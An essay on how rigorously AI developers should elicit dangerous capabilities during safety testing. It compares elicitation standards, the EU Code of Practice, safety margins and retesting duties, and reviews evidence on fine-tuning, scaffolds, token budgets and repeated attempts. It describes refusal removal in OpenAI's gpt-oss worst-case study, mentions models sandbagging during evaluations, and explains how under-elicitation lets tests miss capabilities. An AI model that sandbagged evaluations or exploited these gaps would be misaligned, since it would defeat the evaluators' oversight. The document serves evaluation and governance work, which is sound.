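Sincere effort means that the testers honestly try to get a high score. Google DeepMind's "seek to equip", Microsoft's "concerted efforts" and the "significant effort" in Anthropic's current policy come close to this standard. A company would breach it by deliberately testing half-heartedly, or by skipping a method that its staff expected to work. Only the staff know what they expected, so an outsider would probably need internal messages or a whistleblower to prove a breach. The standard also doesn't require skill, so an honest team with a poor scaffold would still meet it.

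A fixed list is much easier to check. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy used one as its minimum, which was basic fine-tuning for three purposes. A company breaches the standard if it leaves an item out, and anyone with the test logs can see whether it did. Published reports can be enough for a rough check. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, compares the Code's examples of techniques with what eight developers report about their tests. But a list goes out of date, and it doesn't cover quality, so a company can tick off "scaffolding" with a bad scaffold.

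Parity means getting about as much out of the model as the reference attacker could. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines elicitation to include an amount of enhancement "comparable to what a motivated bad actor would carry out". A company falls short if such an attacker would do clearly better. It could test for this before release by giving an independent team the attacker's budget and access; otherwise, it may learn of the shortfall from a real attack.

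Parity fits the inability argument best, because premise 2 of that argument concerns what a reference attacker could obtain. However, it doesn't cover attackers stronger than the one the company has chosen, and it gives little guidance when there is no attacker. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that for misuse, testers need to consider only the capabilities that people can draw out. But a misaligned model acting on its own might use capabilities that no human tester had found.

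A state-of-the-art standard requires testers to use the most advanced methods in the field. A company would breach it by ignoring a better method that was available when it tested the model. Other specialists could spot a breach if they knew how the company had run its tests, but a table of scores would not be enough. The standard does not cover secret methods. It can also require more than is necessary, since a model that fails the easiest tasks by a wide margin may not need the most advanced testing.

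The most demanding standard is maximum capability, as in Amazon's promise to find the "outer bounds" of its models' dangerous capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* also calls for evaluating models "at the upper limit of their abilities". This standard leaves no capability out, but nobody can show that they have met it, because someone might still get a better score however many attempts have failed. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, there are "no principled methods to tell whether capabilities are being optimally elicited". There is also "no clear boundary" for how much elicitation to do, according to the Google DeepMind paper, since there will always be some way to improve a model's performance. The paper leaves the right amount as an open question.

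### The EU Code's wording

The Code gives the clearest version of the state-of-the-art standard. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary tool for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, calls its Safety and Security chapter "the clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

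Appendix 3.2 of that chapter covers elicitation. Companies that sign the Code agree to the following:

1. They will test with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". This applies to the model's capabilities, propensities (how it tends to behave), affordances (what it has access to) and effects, in any combination.
2. They will use "at least state-of-the-art techniques" that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" and also "minimise the risk of model deception during model evaluations (e.g. sandbagging)".
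3. The examples of how to do this are fine-tuning the model, improving the prompts, and adjusting its scaffold, tools, rate limits and test-time compute.
4. At a minimum, they will "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". The scenario is the company's account of how the model might cause large-scale harm.
5. They will also match the model's "expected use context", for instance by giving it scaffolds or tools equivalent to those it will have in use. This includes products that the company plans or is considering. It also includes existing products built on similar models, if the company knows about them and can't rule out a similar use of its own model.

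Points 4 and 5 turn the Code into a combination of standards. If E is the strength of the company's elicitation, the requirement is roughly:

E ≥ max(E_art, E_attacker, E_use)

Here, E_art is the state of the art, E_attacker is what the relevant attackers can do, and E_use is the help the model will get in ordinary products. The state of the art will often be the highest of the three. But a company's own coding product might have a better scaffold than any in published research, and testers would then have to use one at least as good.

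The glossary defines "state of the art" strictly, as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", where "best practice" means what the leading developers themselves accept as best. A company therefore can't defend a weak test by showing that its rivals test in the same way. But the glossary doesn't require companies to measure a model's maximum capability, because it defines elicitation as work toward measuring what "can likely be attained".

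The Code also addresses the objection that weak models don't need advanced testing. One recital allows a less advanced method if it can "conclusively" rule out the risk. Another says that cheaper alternatives should be recognized if a company can show they produce equal or better safety. The techniques in point 3 are only examples, so a company that skipped fine-tuning would not automatically breach the Code, but it would need a good explanation.

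Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams should have access to the model version with the fewest safety mitigations, enough computation for long and repeated runs, and engineers to fix bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. They should also have enough time, and the appendix suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. That is the closest the Code comes to quantifying elicitation effort. But the 20 days cover designing, debugging, running and analyzing the tests, so a company could follow the suggestion and spend only a few days drawing out capabilities.

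These requirements apply to the full risk assessment that a company must complete before it puts a model on the market, not to the lighter tests it runs during development. This gap matters less than the similar one in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, because the company must still do the full assessment even if the model scores low on a light test.

The main weakness is that the company makes the first judgment on almost everything. It writes the risk scenarios, which determine the attackers it has to match, and decides which methods count as state of the art. It must keep a justification for that choice and, on request, give it to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these rules. The AI Office is therefore much better placed than the public to notice a breach.

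The Code is more precise about attackers in its security requirements. Companies must protect their models against several kinds of threat, including outside groups not linked to a state, which the glossary describes as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on an operation. A similar definition for elicitation would make point 4 much easier to test, since a company could hire a team that fits the definition and see what it got from the model.

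### An invented example

Suppose a company tests a new model on a set of cyberattack tasks. The model completes 20% of them with a plain prompt, 45% with a good scaffold and 60% after the testers fine-tune it on similar tasks. The capability threshold is 50%. Suppose also that basic fine-tuning for instructions, tools and refusals adds nothing to the score.

| Standard | What the testers must do | Score | Safety determination |
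|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere effort | Whatever they honestly believe will work best | 20%, 45% or 60% | Below or above the threshold, depending on what the team knows |
| Fixed list of prompting, scaffolding and basic fine-tuning | Complete the list | 45% | Below |
| Parity with an attacker who has an ordinary account | Build a good scaffold | 45% | Below |
| Parity with an attacker who has the weights | Fine-tune the model on the tasks as well | 60% | Above |
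| State of the art | Fine-tune the model on the tasks as well | 60% | Above |
| Maximum capability | Keep looking for better methods | At least 60% | Above |

A team that had worked only with plain prompts could stop at 20% in good faith. A team that expected fine-tuning to help but left it out would breach the sincere-effort standard, even though its score was more than double the first team's. The fixed list gives the wrong answer for a different reason. It lacks one item, task-specific fine-tuning, which would take the model across the threshold.

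The results in the two rows for parity differ because the attackers differ, and both are correct. The model is below the threshold for people who can reach it only through a chat window, and above it for a group that steals the weights.

A company might argue that it doesn't need to use state-of-the-art methods because its case falls under the exception for less advanced ones. That would be hard to defend here, since a score five points below the threshold doesn't conclusively rule anything out.

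Now suppose that fine-tuning had brought the model only to 48%. The company could judge it to be below the threshold under every standard except maximum capability. Under that standard, the testers could never conclude that the model was safe, because an untried method might still add the last two points. They would have to keep testing unless they found a method that did, which would show that the model was dangerous.

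Companies don't always decide based on a single number. In version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025), test scores inform the determination, but it also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Given the 45%, the company's Safety Advisory Group could worry about fine-tuning and ask for more research, or it could accept the figure and recommend no further action.

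### Hard cases

An attacker who steals the weights can fine-tune the model, remove its refusals and run it as often as the computing budget allows. Sincere effort and a fixed list may or may not cover this, and parity covers it only if the company expects a theft. If a company's security keeps out ordinary criminals, any thief who succeeds is probably a very capable group, perhaps backed by a government. A company that wants parity with whoever might realistically hold its weights therefore needs stronger elicitation as its security improves, even though theft becomes less likely.

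If someone publishes a new prompting technique a month after a model's release, the company could still have fully met the first four standards on the day it tested the model. OpenAI's promise, for example, covers only the best "presently-available" scaffolds. Only the maximum capability standard would count missing the technique as a failure, which seems harsh, since nobody could have used a technique that didn't exist. But the safety determination may now be wrong even if the company is not at fault. The Google DeepMind paper warns that such a discovery could reveal that a company released its model without sufficient safeguards. These discoveries are likely because so many people are looking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a competition whose participants found more than 60,000 ways around the guardrails of 19 AI systems, far more than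 any company's testing team could try.

A small developer with little money can afford sincere effort, and perhaps a short list. Parity is no cheaper for it than for a large company, because the attacker's budget is the same in both cases. The Code lets smaller firms give less detail in their reports and ask the AI Office for help finding outside evaluators, but Appendix 3.2 does not exempt them. This is partly because the drafters expected the obligations to apply to few providers. In a statement on the page for the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's chairs said they had assumed there would be only about 5 to 15, and warned that the AI Act's computing threshold might capture hundreds of models within a few years. A small firm that trained one of those models would have to pay for advanced elicitation, share the cost with others or assume that its model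 was more dangerous than its tests showed.

The last case is a capability that only a state could draw out. A standard of parity with a criminal group deliberately excludes this case, and a state-of-the-art standard may miss it because intelligence agencies don't publish their methods. That is acceptable for a threshold about amateurs, but one threshold in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy concerned substantial help to "moderately resourced state programs" working on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The same version let testers set aside surprising advances in "widely accessible" techniques and did not ask them to consider any others. A state weapons program could well have less accessible techniques, so testers could meet the standard and still underestimate what the program could draw out of the model. A company in this position could ask a government to do some of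 the testing, or stop relying on low scores for threats of this kind.

### The argument over flexible wording

Companies can make a reasonable case against precise pledges. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* describes the science of evaluating frontier models as "not fully mature", so a company that commits to a particular method may choose the wrong one. Anthropic's old target of 1% of compute had this weakness. Techniques also change quickly, which is a good reason to avoid a permanent list of them but doesn't justify a word as vague as "appropriate". A pledge to use "state of the art" techniques stays current without amendment and still excludes outdated ones.

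A stronger argument is that thorough testing takes time and effort. OpenAI wrote in its framework that it could release better models more often than before and needed automated tests that could keep pace, with occasional deeper studies to check them. The Google DeepMind paper considers a rule that testers should put in more effort than an attacker would, adjusted for quality, and calls it "likely too conservative and not a good use of effort for improving safety". People who could raise a score by another two points might do more good by improving the safeguards. I think this supports asking testers to match attackers rather than reach the model's maximum capability, but it doesn't support leaving the standard open.

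Companies also have reasons to withhold details of their testing. A full account of how testers got a model to help with a pathogen would help someone who wanted to do the same, and OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarize its results "to protect intellectual property or safety". But a company can publish how many weeks its testers worked, how many attempts they allowed per task and what kinds of fine-tuning they used without revealing any prompts.

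Stelling and colleagues accept that giving companies discretion may be pragmatic while the technical questions remain open. But they suggest that current frameworks may work better for companies' own risk management than for holding companies accountable, because vague wording leaves outsiders so little to check.

This criticism applies especially to elicitation, because a bad test and a weak model produce the same low score. An outsider who sees the 20% in the example can't tell which one caused it. If someone later got 60% from the same model, that would prove only that the company's score was too low. If the company had pledged to use "appropriate" scaffolding, it could reply that its scaffold had seemed appropriate at the time, and even an auditor with every log might not be able to disprove this.

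Companies could choose their own methods and still give up some of their discretion over how much effort is enough. Goemans and colleagues recommend that, whatever the standard, developers document the elicitation process and submit the report and the transcripts of individual runs to independent review. A reviewer could then compare the company's choices with the methods available at the time. Goemans and colleagues also count adherence to outside guidelines as indirect evidence of adequate effort.

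### Safety margins in place of effort

A company that can't test harder can leave more room below the threshold. If s is the measured score, m the safety margin and T the threshold, the company treats the model as below the threshold only if:

s + m < T

In the invented example, T is 50%. A team that stopped at 45%, after the scaffold, would need a margin of at least five points to catch the problem, and a team that stopped at 20%, after the plain prompt, would need at least 30. Ideally, the margin would equal what the untried methods could add, which is 15 points for the first team and 40 for the second. Suppose the second team had read that fine-tuning usually adds about 15 points and used that as its margin. It would calculate 35% and release the model, because its margin would cover the missing fine-tuning but not the missing scaffold.

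Companies that sign the Code must include a safety margin. Under Measure 4.1, the margin must account for capability improvements after the assessment, people getting around safeguards, and weaknesses in the assessment itself, and the measure names under-elicitation as one such weakness. It doesn't specify a size beyond "appropriate", but companies must describe the margin in their reports to the AI Office. Under a related OpenAI rule, if the company can't find an elicitation method that overcomes sandbagging, it can use a "conservative upper bound" on what the model would have scored.

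Margins are hard to estimate because they depend on the results of tests that nobody has run. Companies usually rely on experience with earlier models instead. Suppose that fine-tuning raised the previous model in the example from 15% to 19%. Adding the same four points to the new model's 45% gives 49%, just below the threshold, while assuming the same proportional gain gives 57%, well above it. One earlier result isn't enough to determine which calculation is right, and the new model might respond to fine-tuning differently.

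A longer record of test scores would help, since Goemans and colleagues suggest that the trend across a family of models may offer some evidence against abrupt jumps in capability. But the trend can't show what the models could do with a method that the testers have never used on any of them.

A company that adds 30 points to every score will put expensive safeguards on some harmless models, so it has a reason to choose a smaller margin. Outsiders would struggle to show that it had chosen badly, because there is so little evidence about the right size. A margin can make up for limited testing, but the company has much the same discretion in setting it as in deciding how much to test.

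### Duties to retest

A company can promise to test again instead of guessing what people will discover later. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks had provisions on the timing or frequency of evaluations. The important detail for elicitation is which event triggers a new test.

Amazon promises to evaluate deployed models again before major updates that could meaningfully improve their capabilities. This wouldn't cover a better scaffold from an outside programmer, because that isn't an Amazon update. Just after the passage that METR quotes, OpenAI adds that it takes the uncertainty about elicitation into account, monitors new techniques and reassesses its evaluations "as needed". That covers new techniques from outside the company, but it sets no deadline and lets OpenAI decide when to reassess. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy used a six-month interval, which is easy to check but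 slow. If someone published a powerful technique one month after a test, the old determination could stand for another five months.

The Code uses both approaches. A company must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Such grounds include new tools, more computation for each task, and developments that "materially improve the state of the art of model evaluation methods". The company should finish the update within a "reasonable" time. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

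One exception to the six-month rule applies when the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. A company could claim this exception after outsiders discovered a new prompting technique, arguing that the model itself was the same. That would defeat the rule's purpose, since under-elicitation is a problem precisely when people learn to get more out of an unchanged model. The company would still have to act if the technique undermined its safety case, but it could do so only if it noticed the problem.

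A new test is also useful only if the company can do something about the result. If the model runs on the company's own servers, the company can add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model. Once it has published the weights, it can't take back the copies people have downloaded, so it has to rely on the testing and the safety margin it had before release.

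## How much the choice of method changes the result

A company that sets a safety margin, or decides that it has tested enough, relies on an estimate of how much untried methods would have raised the model's score. Researchers have measured gains from additional methods that range from zero to most of the scoring scale, depending on the task, the model and what the testers had already done.

### Prompting and an early yardstick

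Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to compare methods that people had tested on very different tasks. Ten extra points on a maths test aren't worth the same as ten on a general-knowledge test, so they needed a common unit, and they chose the computation used to train a model. Suppose a model trained with computation C gets a better score once someone adds a new method. They estimated C′, the training computation a developer would need to reach that better score without the method. The "compute-equivalent gain" is then:

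CEG = C′ / C

Most of the surveyed methods improved results more than training the model with five times the computation would have, and some more than twenty times the computation would have. Asking a model to think step by step was equivalent to more than 9 times the training computation on many benchmarks, but it made the model about ten times as expensive to run. Showing it a few solved examples was equivalent to more than 26 times the training computation on one language benchmark and less on others. Fine-tuning a model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine was equivalent to more than 20 times on several tests, and cost about 0.1% as much as the original training.

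Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as training the model, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the computation behind GPT-4, so those percentages would be $500,000 and $5,000. Many more people can afford that than can afford to train a leading model. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggested a "safety buffer", in which protections start at a capability level below the one considered dangerous.

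These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. Developers have also built some of the older methods into their models. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to reason privately before they answer, so testers should now expect a smaller gain from asking for step-by-step thinking. The observation that many methods start to work only when a model is large enough has held up better, so a method that did nothing for last year's model may be worth trying again.

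### Refusals and fine-tuning

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two models called gpt-oss. Anyone can fine-tune a model once its weights are public, so before the release OpenAI's researchers tried to do what a well-funded attacker would do, using the larger of the two models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has technical expertise, can collect specialist data and can spend millions of dollars on computation, but could not build such a model from scratch.

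Wallace and colleagues began by making a reduced-refusal model, which OpenAI calls "helpful-only". They trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the answers the trainers want, in this case answers that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost 0%, and with a little adjustment, the model did as well as before on general benchmarks.

One biology test shows how much refusals can hide a model's ability. It requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and the expert baseline is about 20%. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the full round of fine-tuning, the model scored above the expert baseline. A company that had tested only the released version could have reported that the model had no ability in this area.

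The researchers also trained the model to search the web and to answer biology questions, including questions about laboratory protocols that another OpenAI model had inserted errors into. Scores rose substantially on many tests, but Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to browsing and the removal of refusals, so the extra biology training probably added less. On a test of finding mistakes in protocols, the model scored below the expert baseline of 54% even after training on similar material. It beat OpenAI's o3, which the company had already placed below its "High" threshold, by one point on one of the four main biology tests and did worse on the other three.

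Fine-tuning improved hacking much less. The team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and blocked websites that contained the solutions. On professional-level challenges kept out of training, the score rose slightly, but by too little to rule out chance. On five simulated networks, every model they tested scored zero unless it got hints. Fine-tuning had no refusals to remove, because the original model had never refused these tasks. Browsing had helped a lot in biology but was almost useless here. Even after training with the browser, the model didn't try to use it 74% of the time, and it found something helpful only 4% of the time.

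The team then tried having the model propose several next steps and choose the best one, and training it on a stronger model's successful solutions. No method added more than four percentage points.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning alone wouldn't have made gpt-oss skilled at hacking, but weaker evidence about what an attacker could do with better software around the model (a better scaffold). Many of the failures involved misjudging time limits, mishandling tools or giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues regard these as weaknesses in the model's general ability to work alone. Under METR's 2024 guidelines, some might count as spurious failures, which testers should fix. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffolds were basic and that other researchers had got better results by having a model delegate work to copies of itself. Even with a better scaffold, though, the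 model would have had to improve a lot from its score of zero to become skilled at hacking.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach "High" capability in either area, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company asked outsiders to review the method, not repeat the experiment, because few organisations outside the major developers have the equipment and expertise to repeat it.

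METR (2025) was one of the reviewers and made 17 recommendations, seven of them about elicitation. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight, plus one partly addressed. Some of the advice improved the experiment. METR had urged OpenAI to separate failures caused by refusals from those caused by a lack of ability, and to train on material closer to the protocol test. The second suggestion led to the protocols with planted errors.

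The review was narrow. OpenAI would consider only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days. It didn't ask METR about better-funded actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the new weights. When METR asked what scores would count as "High", OpenAI replied that it had internal thresholds but did not share them. Readers can therefore judge fairly well how hard OpenAI tried, but not how close the results came to the "High" threshold. METR published its comments under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve them.

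### Scaffolds and tools

A recent measurement of how much a scaffold can change a model's score comes from ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test in which a model plays unfamiliar puzzle games and has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the test, published two headline scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. Because ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning, this result is only an analogy for tests of dangerous capabilities.

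The model was the same, but the scaffold (ARC Prize calls it a "harness") was different. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and it summarises the history when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results and total costs at each level of reasoning effort:

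| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The headline scores come from different effort levels, but the gap is nearly as large when both setups use maximum effort. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard version and maximum effort. The adapter was also cheaper at every effort level, so cost wouldn't have kept anyone from using it.

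The gain from extra reasoning depends on the scaffold. Going from low to maximum effort added 45 points on the standard scaffold and less than one point on the adapter. A tester who measured that gain on one scaffold and applied the figure to the other would be badly wrong.

OpenAI had already found the cause while testing an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026) explains that the official scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the oldest messages instead of dropping them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about one-sixth as much.

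OpenAI investigated because it was puzzled by a low score on a test where it wanted a high one. Its staff would have less reason to look for such a fault behind a low score on a bioweapons test. The two settings are standard in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, so a test for dangerous capabilities that left them out could record less capability than ordinary customers already get.

ARC Prize has a good reason to keep its standard scaffold, since it lets readers compare models from different companies under the same conditions. Comparing scores from different scaffolds is misleading. TNW reports that many articles, including one of its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard scaffold. Astra scored 62.7% on that scaffold.

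This result isn't a reason to expect a 37-point gain on a test of dangerous capabilities. The puzzle games require long series of moves, so a model that doesn't retain its plans is at a severe disadvantage. A long cyberattack also takes many steps, but answering a single question about a virus doesn't.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a setup where it could write and run code. For one maze game with guards and patrols, Astra built separate programs to find a route, handle combat and predict the patrols. ARC Prize says these results show the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no such help. Combined performance is the relevant measure for a danger test, since a real attacker would also have a computer.

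### Longer runs

Researchers usually measure test-time compute in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Testers limit the tokens, time or money a model can use on each attempt, partly to keep costs down. Until recently these limits made little difference in cybersecurity tests, because models tended to get stuck early and kept failing even with a bigger budget.

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in March 2026, reports experiments by AISI and Irregular, a security company. AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular gave them up to 1,000 turns. Recent models could make use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved around 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget increased from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

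Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget. If S is the success rate, B the budget, B₀ the starting budget and g the gain from each doubling, then:

S(B) ≈ S(B₀) + g × log₂(B / B₀)

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings of the token budget, each adding around 5.4 percentage points. At that rate, reaching 55% would take 1.25 billion tokens. Each extra point takes more tokens than the last, but testers have no obvious place to stop.

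The larger budgets were still cheap. AISI paid about $10 for an average run at the 50-million limit and less than $60 for the most expensive one. Running a set of 71 tasks five times each at the average price would cost about $3,550 per model. A developer that spends far more than that on training can't easily claim that it can't afford these tests, although newer models and longer tasks may cost more.

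AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a follow-up from later in 2026, converts the gains into time horizons, meaning the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For one recent model, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the most capable models, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. For safety margins, it matters whether an earlier model's gain carries over as a fixed amount or as a proportion. Adding the first model's gain of 200 minutes to the 2-hour figure gives 5 hours and 20 minutes. Multiplying the 2 hours by six, the factor by which the first model's horizon grew, gives 12 hours, which is much closer to 14.

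Two cases aren't enough to establish a rule, and the 14-hour estimate is uncertain. AISI said in an earlier post that the longest task in this set was 12 hours long, so the estimate probably extends beyond anything the testers measured. The best models were already solving nearly all of the longest tasks with 2.5 million tokens.

Small token budgets lower a model's results most on long tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week of work takes billions. A limit that is generous for short tasks can therefore make long ones impossible. AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

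*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Its abstract reports no plateau on this range or on a smaller industrial one. However, the samples are small. AISI based its average of 22 steps for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on about ten runs, and it had only about five runs for several other models at the largest budgets.

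Outside cybersecurity, the results are mixed. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five other tests with the same simple scaffold, making five attempts at each task under each of two conditions. The model could retry in both conditions, but it learned whether its answer was right in only one. The table shows average gains in points.

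| Test | Usual budget | Larger budget | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from splitting the larger budget into ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 2.8 |
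| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 28.3 |

The gains of about 12 points varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems. The small gains on the two programming tests are weak evidence of a plateau, because the usual budgets were already large and the researchers less than doubled them. A much better example is HealthBench, where a budget 625 times larger added almost nothing to the score.

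### Repeated attempts

The last column of the table concerns a different way to spend tokens. Instead of making one long attempt, a tester or an attacker can start afresh many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and about a 92% chance in fifty. At AISI's average of $10 per run, fifty attempts would cost $500, so a model that usually fails can still be very useful to an attacker willing to keep trying.

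The same arithmetic applies to testers. If they run a task five times, as McFadyen and colleagues did under each condition, they have a 77% chance of missing a capability that appears in 5% of runs. They would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A few runs without a success are therefore weak evidence that the true rate is zero.

The formula can also exaggerate what an attacker gains, because the attempts may not be independent. A 5% average might mean the model has a small chance against every target, or that it always beats one target in 20 and never the rest. In the second case, a thousand attempts would still succeed against only 5% of the targets. If the model has a 10% chance against half the targets and no chance against the other half, the average is still 5%, but ten attempts succeed against 33% of the targets instead of the 40% given by the formula, and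 no number of attempts gets past 50%. Testers can check for this by repeating each task and reporting the results task by task.

Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to their results for gpt-oss and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success on every challenge, 28 attempts would be enough. The much higher estimate suggests that the model had almost no chance of solving some of the challenges on any single attempt.

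Attackers must also be able to recognise a success. This is often easy in hacking, where the program either gains access or doesn't. But someone with ten different recipes for growing a pathogen may need a laboratory and a lot of time to tell which one works. If each recipe has a 5% chance of working and he picks one at random, his chance of success is still 5%, the same as with a single recipe.

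McFadyen and colleagues measured how much a model gains from knowing whether its answers are right. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model submit further answers raised its success by 25.2 points when it learned whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it didn't. Even the lower figure is a generous estimate, because the researchers gave credit if any of the answers was correct. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most of the tests. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. The 28-point gain on HealthBench in the table likewise assumes that someone can pick out the best of ten attempts.

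One way to choose a response without knowing the correct answer is to take the most common one, but this helps only if the model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake. Wallace and colleagues found that this did not improve results on a set of multiple-choice biology questions. Another way is to have a second model judge the responses, which McFadyen and colleagues say recovered much of the loss on some tests in a small pilot.

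Failed attempts can also expose the attacker. Suppose each attempt against a live system has a 5% chance of success, and each failure carries a 10% chance that the defenders notice and shut the attacker out. Each attempt then has a 9.5% chance of discovery, and the attacker's chance of ever getting in is 5 / 14.5, or about 34%, however long he is willing to continue. Wallace and colleagues make a similar point about their 367 attempts. That many might be practical for someone searching open-source code for flaws on his own computer, but would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden in another organisation's network.

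Splitting a token budget into several attempts doesn't always work better than making one long attempt. On the maths problems, three of the newer models did worse when McFadyen and colleagues divided the largest budget into ten short attempts than when they used it all on one. On the programming tests, splitting helped only near the largest budgets, because each attempt needed enough tokens to make progress. A tester who tries only one way of using the budget may miss the better one.

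### Experiments that separate the methods

A final score doesn't show which method produced it. The AI Security Institute has a checklist for experiments that can show this. Under the checklist, researchers first choose a baseline and a type of analysis, and run a small pilot. As in METR's guidelines, they tune on separate tasks, and they report both the methods that worked and those that failed. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for registering evaluations in advance and reporting them.

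The failed methods may be the most useful part of the record for a company that wants to show a model is safe, because they are direct evidence that an attacker couldn't get much more out of it. The attempts on gpt-oss that added four points or less support OpenAI's argument more than another high-scoring prompt would.

Adding methods to the baseline one at a time can miss combinations that work well together. Testing every combination would avoid this, but six on-or-off methods make 64 combinations, too many to run on a large set of tasks. Building the strongest setup the team can manage and then removing one part at a time takes fewer runs. For Astra on ARC-AGI-3, starting from the adapter at maximum effort, removing the reasoning would lower the score by about two points, and replacing the scaffold would lower it by about 36. The team could then see which part deserved more work.

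### When more effort stops helping

Limited testing can support a claim that a model is safe only if scores eventually stop rising with more effort. The best evidence that it can be enough comes from tests where this happened. The scores of all six models that McFadyen and colleagues ran on HealthBench levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On three of their five tests, more than 90% of the unsuccessful runs without feedback ended because the model kept repeating essentially the same answer, well before it ran out of tokens, so continuing those runs would probably not have helped.

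Irregular suggests choosing a sensible budget by calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost falls at first as the budget grows, because runs that were too short begin to succeed. Later it rises, because more of the money goes to runs that were never going to succeed. The budget with the lowest cost per success suits a tester who wants value for money, but it is too low as a safety standard, because an attacker who needs only one success may be willing to pay twice that cost. AISI is working on a stricter rule, a "minimum informative budget", based on whether the model has stopped reaching harder tasks as its budget grows.

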